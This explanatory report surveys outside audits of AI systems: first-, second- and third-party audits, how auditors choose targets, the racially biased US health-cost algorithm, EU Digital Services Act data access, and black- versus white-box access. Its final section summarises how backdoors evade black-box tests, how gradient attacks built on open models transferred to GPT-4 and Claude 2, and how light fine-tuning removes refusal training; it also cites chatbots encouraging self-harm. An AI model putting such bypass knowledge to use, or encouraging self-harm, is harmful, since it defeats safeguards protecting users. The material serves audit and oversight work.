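# Third-Party Audits of AI by Civil Society, Academics and Researchers

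## First-, second- and third-party audits and what each can see

An AI audit checks the behaviour of an AI system, or of the organisation responsible for it, against a claim, a standard, a law or an expectation. Companies audit their own systems, and customers audit what they buy. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and independent research organisations audit AI systems from outside, often uninvited. These outside audits have covered hiring software, face recognition, welfare-fraud scoring and criminal risk scores, and have exposed failures that the companies' own figures did not show.

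US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose which patients should receive extra care. It ranked patients by their predicted future health costs, which it predicted competently. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recount that outside researchers found in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients with comparable illnesses, so a low predicted cost did not mean a low need. Scoring patients on something closer to need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A vendor could truthfully have reported that the algorithm predicted cost accurately, and readers of that figure would not have learned that it passed over sick patients.

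### The parts of an audit

In that case the auditors were the researchers, and the auditee was the company behind the algorithm. The researchers' standard was that equally sick patients should have an equal chance of extra care. For evidence, they compared the algorithm's scores with measures of illness, and their report was a paper in the journal *Science*. The last part of any audit is its consequence, which is what the auditee, a customer or a regulator does about the finding, if anything.

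An audit differs from other research because it judges performance against a standard. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) define audits as evaluations of performance relative to expected behaviour, within a broader process of holding someone accountable. Without that condition, almost any study could be called an audit. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) ask what would distinguish an audit of Twitter from the large body of ordinary research on Twitter, which for years was the social media platform researchers studied most.

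Audit evidence applies to the version of the system that was tested. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the face recognition software in the UK's Police National Database and found higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin. The vendor, Cognitec, replied that several upgrades had since improved accuracy and reduced bias. Both statements could be true, since the trade news site Biometric Update reported in December 2025 that the police database ran version 5.5 while the current version was 5.9. The vendor's reply therefore did not describe the searches police were running. For reasons like this, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want an audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, along with its scope, reasoning and recommended fixes.

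### Three relations to the company

In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) cites a rare public example from 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Staff can read the code, question the engineers and run tests before release, when problems are easiest to fix. But the company also decides what they test and whether to publish the results. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, a technology that later proved central to its product plans. Internal audits also have a less obvious bias toward the company's customers. A firm that sells software to police departments, for example, attends first to what officers want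 from it, which may differ from what the people they stop want.

A second-party audit is carried out by someone bound to the company by contract, typically a customer. A New York school district bought face recognition from SN Technologies, which had claimed that the underlying algorithm misidentified Black men twice as often as white men, and Black women ten times as often. The district hired an accountancy firm, Freed Maxick, to audit the claims, and the firm put the ratios at four and sixteen, according to Biometric Update. But Patrick Grother, who led biometric testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said that the numbers in the dispute were "not even close" to NIST's own. A customer's audit can cast doubt on a vendor's claim without establishing the right figure, and a customer will usually ask only about what it is paying for.

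A third-party audit comes from a body independent of both the company and its customers. The news organisation ProPublica conducted a famous one of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A more recent example concerns Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates for thousands of American customers. *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026) describes an analysis, first reported by Business Insider, of 1,427 alerts that the cameras sent to police in Roseville, California, in 2023 and 2024. Of the alerts about stolen cars or cars used in felonies, 71% were based on a misread plate.

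The headline overstates this a little, because 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Suppose that 100,000 cars pass a camera and ten of them are wanted. The camera catches all ten but also misreads 25 ordinary plates as wanted ones. Then 25 of the 35 alerts are wrong, about 71%, although only one car in 4,000 set off a false alarm. A vendor could therefore quote an excellent accuracy figure for a system whose alerts are mostly false, but the share of false alerts matters more to the drivers whom police stop.

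Most outsiders have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets an auditor inspect a model's internal parameters and computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access permits far more scrutiny.

Timing also puts outside auditors at a disadvantage. In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) observes that the most independent auditors can usually start only after a system's release, when the harm may already have happened, and that they may not notice when the company changes the system during an audit.

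### Why one audit can carry several names

Definitions of these audits differ in how they treat contracts. Raji and colleagues follow the convention of older auditing fields, in which a second-party auditor is the other party to a contract, or someone that party has hired, and a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. Their example of a third-party auditor is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. They write that journalists, academics and non-profits have exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems, but that convention does not count this work as auditing.

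Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify any hired contractor as a second-party auditor and reserve "third-party" for people with no contractual relationship to the auditee. This makes the Myanmar assessment a second-party audit and ProPublica's journalism the model of a third-party audit. Inioluwa Deborah Raji is an author of both papers, which appeared in 2022, so the difference in definitions is hardly a disagreement between opposing groups.

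The word "audit" has two histories. Hartmann and colleagues trace one to verification and compliance work by accountants and inspectors. The other comes from the "audit studies" of social science, field experiments that government economists first developed to detect racial discrimination in housing. An accountant needs the client's books, but a researcher can test landlords for discrimination without their permission, and much outside auditing of AI descends from this second practice. Commercial interests partly determine which sense prevails. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standard-setting and venture capital, and urges researchers to consider whose vision of auditing they mean when they use the term.

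Two audits of hiring software show how the labels "second-party" and "third-party" can mislead. HireVue, which sells video interview assessments, hired the auditing company ORCAA. It then required people to accept a legal agreement before reading the report, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. Its competitor pymetrics worked with academic researchers, who examined its code and tested the system on deliberately biased data. According to Bogen, the researchers published their contract, protocol and budget, and pymetrics paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results. The company could not edit or suppress findings except to protect proprietary information. Many scholars still signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics was marketing the work as a "third-party audit" when it had funded the audit and its own employees had co-written it.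 Calling the audit "second-party" would acknowledge that funding, but it would also put the audit in the same category as HireVue's, despite its much better terms.

It is clearer to classify audits by how the auditor gained access. In a commissioned audit, the auditee chooses and pays an outside firm, as HireVue and pymetrics did. Raji and colleagues warn that if the auditee also sets the scope and access, the audit may be functionally indistinguishable from a first-party one. Experimental evidence from environmental inspection suggests that being paid by the auditee makes auditors less accurate. A narrow question also limits what an audit can find. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

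In an agreed-access audit, the company gives a third party access but does not set the conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did an audit of this kind when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. The access is voluntary, so the company can narrow or withdraw it. Bogen notes that METR itself has cautioned against treating its earlier model evaluations with AI companies as meaningful oversight.

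An uninvited audit is done without the company's cooperation, and sometimes without testing the system itself. Essex Police, in England, reported that its live face recognition had produced one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, and said it would set the matching threshold at 0.6 or above so that false matches would fall evenly across demographic groups. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the 0.6 figure came from tests of an NEC algorithm used by other police forces, whereas Essex used one made by Corsight. This does not settle whether the Corsight system treats groups unequally, but it means that the evidence Essex offered does not show that the system treats them equally.

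| Kind of audit | Access | Who chooses the question | Who pays | Power to publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | Full, including before release | The company | The company | The company decides, and usually keeps results private | Staff must criticise their own employer's product |
| Second-party, by a customer | What the contract allows | The customer | The customer | Depends on the contract | The customer's concerns may not be those of the people affected |
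| Commissioned | Documents, staff and sometimes code, as the company permits | The company, sometimes jointly with the auditor | The company | Depends on the contract; often restricted | The auditor has a financial reason to please |
| Agreed-access | What the company grants, sometimes including internal documents or unreleased models | The auditor, within that access | Varies | The auditor sets the conclusions; the company may protect confidential details | The company can narrow or end the access |
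| Uninvited | Usually black-box access, public records or data the auditor collects | The auditor | Grants, donations or a newsroom | Free, subject to legal risk | The auditor cannot see inside and usually arrives after release |

These categories are less distinct in practice. The pymetrics contract gave its auditors more freedom to publish than many commissioned audits allow, and an agreed-access audit can come with funding from the auditee. Bogen prefers to treat independence as a matter of degree. The things to check are who chose the systems and questions to audit, who controlled disclosure, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same company.

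### Who the outside auditors are

*Who Audits the Auditors?* was the first broad survey of the field. Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed leading practitioners and collected 152 survey replies, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. The third-party auditors they name include newsrooms (ProPublica, The Markup and the Associated Press), the American Civil Liberties Union, the non-profit Upturn, the law firm Foxglove, independent academics and government bodies such as NIST. Some of these groups also do contract work, so the same organisation can be a third party in one audit and a second party in another.

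Second-party auditors, who work under contract, often lacked the access they needed. In the survey, 58% of them reported lacking necessary data or technical access, compared with 50% of third-party auditors and no first-party auditors. The sample included only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so the difference between those two groups amounts to about one person. The gap between first-party auditors and the other two groups is harder to attribute to chance.

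Third-party auditors had more freedom to publish. Half said they always disclose their results, while first- and second-party auditors more often said they could not. Publishing was uncommon among all three kinds, however. Of 43 auditors asked in the survey for a link to their process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results, and several cited client confidentiality. Respondents still admired auditors who publish. Asked to name the best auditors, they most often picked Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA, followed by Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, who are known for their audits of facial analysis products. Buolamwini and Raji co-wrote the survey, which may have influenced the answers.

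Of the 152 replies, 124 came from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and one each came from Africa, Asia and South America. Among those who replied, 80% of auditors had recommended changes to an AI system that the auditee never made. 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure, which auditors have little means of applying if they cannot publish.

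## Choosing what to audit and what to measure it against

An auditor without a client has to choose which systems to audit. Regulators in some fields inspect everyone, as US health authorities do with nursing homes, but nobody has the staff to do that for AI systems. Outside auditors instead look for signs that something has gone wrong, or for lists of the systems in use. All of these leads miss some systems, and auditors who don't account for this will mostly test systems that harm people who are good at drawing attention to their problems.

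### Where targets come from

Complaints are a useful signal of what to audit. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that complaints about US nursing homes predicted how those homes performed at later inspections. But a low number of complaints can mean either that there are few problems or that few people report them.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) used duplicate reports about street trees in New York to separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the problem exists, and the rate of further reports before an inspection shows how readily people in that area report things. If reports arrive at an average rate λ, the average wait for the first one is 1/λ. For example, a hazard waits about ten days for its first report in a district where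 residents file three reports a month about each hazard, and about thirty days where they file one. The paper found that people reported comparable incidents about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reporting rates rose with income, education, population density and the white share of the population.

*Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) found a similar pattern in complaints about heating and hot water to New York's city helpline. Among buildings in similar condition, residents' tendency to complain varied with their socioeconomic status, household type and command of English. But Raji and colleagues note that early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator came, if anything, more often from minority neighbourhoods, although later ones showed the more familiar bias.

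These studies concern trees and boilers. The problem is probably worse for AI, because a tenant knows when the heating is off, but a patient who misses out on extra care because an algorithm ranked them too low may never learn that a score exists.

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from news articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on contributors' submissions, and 9,218 in an automated monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Before a harm appears in either, someone must detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If only half of the remaining harms passed each of these six stages, a database would contain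 fewer than 2% of all harms.

Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can spread on social media and reach a database within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, which journalists may never report. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), news coverage also favours surprising or controversial events, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that it favours large English-speaking companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of incidents in AIAAIC, another public database, were in the United States. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors supplied 84% of submissions. Most of those who described their methods send in articles they happen to come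 across, so the database partly reflects what a small group of people read.

Incident records largely omit harms that develop slowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) attributes this to the definition of an incident as a single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example of a harm these records miss. It also found that every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

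Incident reports are more useful for finding problems to audit than for counting harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some of the twelve described one person, while another covered an OpenAI statement about its users in general. The estimated number of harms for 2025 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

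Government documents can reveal a system before anyone complains about it. Procurement records list what public bodies buy, but *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found that free, cheap and donated AI tools often bypass a city's purchasing department. According to *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), the records also miss software that agencies build themselves and AI that a supplier adds to a contract for something else. An auditor who relies on these records will therefore mostly find expensive products that vendors sold openly as AI.

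Public registers and disclosure laws cover some of what procurement records miss. New York's POST Act requires the city's police to publish which surveillance technologies they use. US federal agencies must give notice when they create or change a system of records about identifiable people, and these notices sometimes point to an algorithm. Journalists can also search Algorithm Tips, a database of algorithms in public agencies. All three sources concern government, so they are unlikely to include a landlord's tenant-screening software or an insurer's pricing model, and a list of systems doesn't show which ones do harm.

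Freedom-of-information requests can produce documents that no register includes. But the requester has to know roughly what to ask for, and agencies can often withhold a vendor's trade secrets. Freedom-of-information laws also generally do not cover private companies. Tips from employees or affected people sometimes provide information about these companies, but they tend to come from people who know a journalist or a researcher, and a tipster may have a grudge.

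These sources are worth comparing. If a procurement file shows that a city uses an algorithm to score benefit claimants, but the city has received no complaints about it, the reason may be that these claimants seldom complain.

### From a worry to a testable question

Suppose a tenants' group suspects that an online platform hides housing adverts from some users. The question "Is it biased?" is hard to test because it doesn't specify a group, a decision or a standard. Raji and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the platform violates the disparate treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or religion. The auditor can then look for evidence that the trait itself changed who saw the advert, perhaps by creating pairs of user profiles that differ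 only in that trait.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also covers disparate impact, in which an employer applies the same rule to everyone but the rule disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot justify it as necessary for the job. Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If a hiring tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold. An auditor can calculate this from outcomes alone, without knowing how the tool works. The same figures would not establish disparate treatment, so the data an auditor needs depends on which legal provision the audit tests.

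A company's or public body's own claim is often the quickest standard to use, since whoever made it can hardly object to it. Essex Police's statement about its matching threshold, for instance, was specific enough for Big Brother Watch to check where the number came from. A technical standard lets other testers repeat the measurement. But companies choose which claims to make and often help write the standards, so a system can meet both and still do harm.

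When no law or claim covers a concern, auditors can use a template from Mengesha and colleagues that specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. In their example, they ask in how many conversations per year a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. A question limited to teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would be too narrow, because it would leave out adults and nonfatal attempts that involved the same mechanism.

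The template was designed for tracking trends, and it produces a number without indicating how high is too high. Bogen advises auditors to define the result that would cause concern before they run the test. Otherwise both they and the company can decide whether the number is bad after seeing it.

Bogen places audits on a spectrum from exploratory to specific. A specific test against a defined requirement is good at forcing action, because a failure can trigger a repair or keep a product off the market. An exploratory audit is less decisive but can find harms nobody had thought to list. It is usually better to explore first and narrow the question afterwards. Starting with a ready-made metric is risky because the mistake may be in the metric itself.

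### Cost as a stand-in for need

The algorithm that chose US patients for extra care would have passed an audit against its industry's standard, which was how well it predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries had used that measure to evaluate ten widely used algorithms, including this one. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues asked in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* whether cost was the right thing to predict.

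The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the following year. For its care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

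The researchers tested whether Black and White patients with the same risk score R had the same average outcome Y, written E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]. This is one of several definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once, a conflict that also underlies the dispute over COMPAS. The result of the test depended on which outcome Y stood for.

The algorithm looked fair when measured against cost but not when measured against health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic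 conditions.

To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance.

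A second experiment gives a better idea of what a working replacement might achieve. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label, which is the outcome the algorithm learns to predict. They looked at the patients each algorithm placed in roughly the top 3%.

| Label | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
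|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group but missed some of the most expensive patients. Doctors had corrected little of the problem themselves. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

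The researchers had studied only one hospital, which might have been unusual, so the manufacturer's repeat of their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country was a useful check. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label combining health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers had taken no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they had finished their own analysis, which makes the company's confirmation more credible.

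The original design can reasonably be defended, since care programmes exist partly to save money and patients with high future costs might benefit most from them. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this but reply that the programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, which favours using avoidable costs or illness as the label. The data alone cannot settle which label is right. Like the health systems, the researchers assumed that the sickest patients gain most from extra care, but they did not test this. Their audit does show that the developer's choice of target mattered, because reasonable alternatives selected very different patients for help.

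### Which questions developers leave to outsiders

Developers of large AI models also choose what to examine, and they leave a good deal out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares how 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties, cover seven kinds of social impact. The table counts a developer's report as covering an impact even if the report mentions it only vaguely. The third-party entries are evaluations of particular models, so one study can account for many entries.

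| Social impact | Developers' release reports covering it | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Labour of data workers and content moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

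Outsiders did far more work than developers on bias and unequal performance, but they shared the developers' preference for sensitive content, which made up about half of all third-party entries. None of their entries covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, because outsiders would struggle to find out who those people are. Interviews with workers might help fill this gap, but sending more prompts to a model will not.

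Reuel and colleagues also scored the detail of each evaluation from 0 to 3. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favors third parties because a developer's release report scored zero for every impact it omitted, while a third-party study was scored only on the impacts it had set out to examine. The search for third-party papers also kept only peer-reviewed ones. The scores measure how fully an evaluation was described, not how good the evaluation was.

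Interviews with ten people from model developers help explain the omissions. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject", and developers' reporting of environmental impacts fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Third-party evaluators have their own bias towards famous products, and most of their evaluations covered American models, followed by Chinese ones. An auditor looking for something neglected would do better to examine privacy, or a less popular model, than to test again whether a leading chatbot produces hate speech.

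### Signs of a badly scoped audit

The object of an audit can be too large for anyone to examine. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the recommender systems of very large platforms, and Raji and colleagues point out that no auditor could cover such a platform alone. An audit of "the platform" will probably produce general remarks that no engineer can act on. An audit question can also be so narrow that a pass means little. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes, for example, that New York City's law on hiring tools requires a test of only one type of bias, by race and gender. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessment schemes can neglect the harms that affect people most.

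Another common fault is auditing what is convenient. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness measurements while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked at all. Similar doubts arise when the audited company helps to frame the questions, as pymetrics did.

Auditors can also check whether the measure they use is the same quantity the system was built to predict. If it is, as when actuaries graded the health algorithm on cost, the audit can show how well the system predicts that quantity but not that it is the wrong quantity to predict.

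## Getting access to a system and knowing what that access can prove

Auditors with a testable question still need evidence, and their access limits which questions they can answer. Some methods need nothing from the company, while others require it to let auditors into its offices and show them its code. More cooperation usually brings deeper evidence, but an uncooperative company's product is sometimes easy to study.

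### Methods that need little or no help from the company

To use public records, auditors need cooperation from a public body but not from its supplier. The records are useful for showing how a system treated people in the past. Hartmann and colleagues cite Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud, which frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model from the city through freedom-of-information requests, which is more access than many companies give auditors they invite. But the city had stopped using the model by the time the journalists published, and old records cannot show how a current version behaves. Agencies often release only documentation, as they did to researchers studying the algorithm that Austria's employment service used on jobseekers. Documentation can show which factors the designers chose, but not how often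 the system is wrong.

Scraping means collecting public web pages with a program. It can show what a site displayed at a particular time, but not why. Before three German state elections in September 2026, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch examined when Google showed AI-generated answers about them. The main finding, according to *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026), was that Google's practice was opaque and hard to follow. Public results can reveal such inconsistency, but explaining it would take information from inside Google.

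Collecting public posts has become harder for researchers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Scraping does not depend on companies providing such tools, but companies have sued people who do it.

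A paired test gives a system two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the name on a job application. If the scores differ consistently over many pairs, the name caused the difference. Some systems respond to a person's history, so auditors create automated accounts and give each one a different history. On YouTube, one account might watch mainstream news and another partisan videos, and the auditor then compares their recommendations. Hartmann and colleagues cite research arguing that YouTube's recommender was prone to suggesting extreme content. Test accounts can show that a certain viewing history leads to such suggestions, but not how many real viewers have that history or would click on the suggested videos.

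Many companies sell access to their models through a programming interface, or API, so an auditor can pay to send thousands of controlled inputs. The audits that began with Gender Shades tested commercial facial analysis products this way. In August 2026 the non-profit AI lab Transluce used APIs to study 24 language models in *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The researchers had to deal with two common problems. First, an API can behave differently from the product people use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can include the user's email address in the text it sends to the model, but the automated version leaves it out, so the researchers had to reconstruct the missing text. Second, different hosting companies can run the same model at different numerical precision, so the researchers sent all their requests for some models to a single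 host.

Even a careful API audit cannot show how often real users send the inputs that cause trouble. To find out, auditors can ask users to donate data by exporting their account histories or installing a browser extension that records what they see. Users' data can also record clicks. An outsider who queries Google sees the AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, but not what people do next. *AI Overviews kosten laut Feldversuch 40 Prozent der Klicks* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports a field experiment in which clicks on external sites were 39.8% lower in searches with an AI Overview. However, volunteers who donate data may differ from other users, and a small panel will include few members of any minority.

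### The EU's legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The research must concern systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children.

The article provides two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already publicly accessible, such as a searchable library of public posts. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and collect only the data they need for their research. They don't have to belong to a university, so non-profits can use this route.

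Article 40(4) covers data that the company does not publish, and its conditions are stricter. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, must first vet the researcher. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guidance, lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
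- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the data and time frames they request are necessary and proportionate;
- study systemic risk in the EU and the measures taken against it;
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

Ireland matters most because many platforms have their European headquarters there, and the regulator in a platform's home country makes the final decision. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. According to the law firm Matheson's briefing *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the company may then ask for changes to the request, and the parties may go to mediation, before the researcher gets access. The regulator can later withdraw that access.

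The EU adopted the detailed rules for this second route in July 2025 and opened its application portal on 28 October. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data that day. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process, but the Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, almost four months later, that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator objected, among other things, that the team had given too little detail about its commercial independence and too little proof of data security.

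Researchers had submitted 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said that month that no researcher had yet obtained access, although guidance for applicants was improving. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

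AlgorithmWatch announced only that it was requesting Google's data, and Weller's account rules out an approval before September. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), however, states that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. The law does not define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. Such a dataset might show how many teenagers saw a type of video but not the sequence of videos any one of them saw. Anyone comparing several platforms must file a separate application for each. Weller advised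 combining whatever the law provides with scraping, APIs and donated data.

The route to public data has produced more enforcement. The Commission has accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and, in its first decision of this kind, fined X. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) puts the fine at €120 million, for several breaches. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access and gave X six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

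Article 40 will soon cover ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Researchers could then investigate how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, and that it is unclear how far the duties cover conversations without a web search. The public-data route may also yield little, because most chatbot conversations are private.

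Article 40 does not cover most of the systems in this field, such as hiring tools and welfare-fraud scores. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no equivalent right. They also want vetted access for journalists and campaign groups, who will often fail the requirement to belong to a research organisation.

### Inside the company

An auditor who needs confidential material can work at the company's premises under supervision. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The pymetrics audit had some of the same features, since the company let outside researchers examine its code under a contract. An auditor with this access can establish how a company built its system and whether its internal records match its public claims,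 but not what happens to people after a customer installs the product. The auditor also still depends on the company to produce the right records.

White-box access goes further than black-box access because auditors can read the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and retrain the model. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for the many forms of access between the two, and "outside-the-box" for access to information about how a company developed and deployed a system, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

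They argue against relying on black-box access, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors must guess which inputs matter, and typical test sets miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Black-box testing also cannot separate a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request because the model learned to refuse or because a filter blocked its answer, and an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell which. If only the filter prevented the answer, the model would give it once the filter was removed.

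With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures methodically. The auditor calculates how small changes to the input would affect the output, makes the most damaging change and repeats the process. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this technique on openly available models, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones. This supports their case for white-box access, because these attacks on black-box systems depended on white-box access to other models. It also shows that outsiders can sometimes find failures in a closed model without the company's permission.

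Another white-box test is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. An auditor who can only send prompts may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it has only been trained not to show it.

Auditors can also look for evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only on the questions the auditor thought to ask. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs according to the user's politics. If the auditor finds no such difference, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to users' politics. Casper and colleagues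 concede that these methods are imperfect and that thoroughly explaining a large model remains an open problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues want other forms of access as well, which is compatible with this view. The form that matters most depends on the question. The researchers who exposed the US health algorithm needed patients' medical records, because they could not have learned from the model's weights who was ill.

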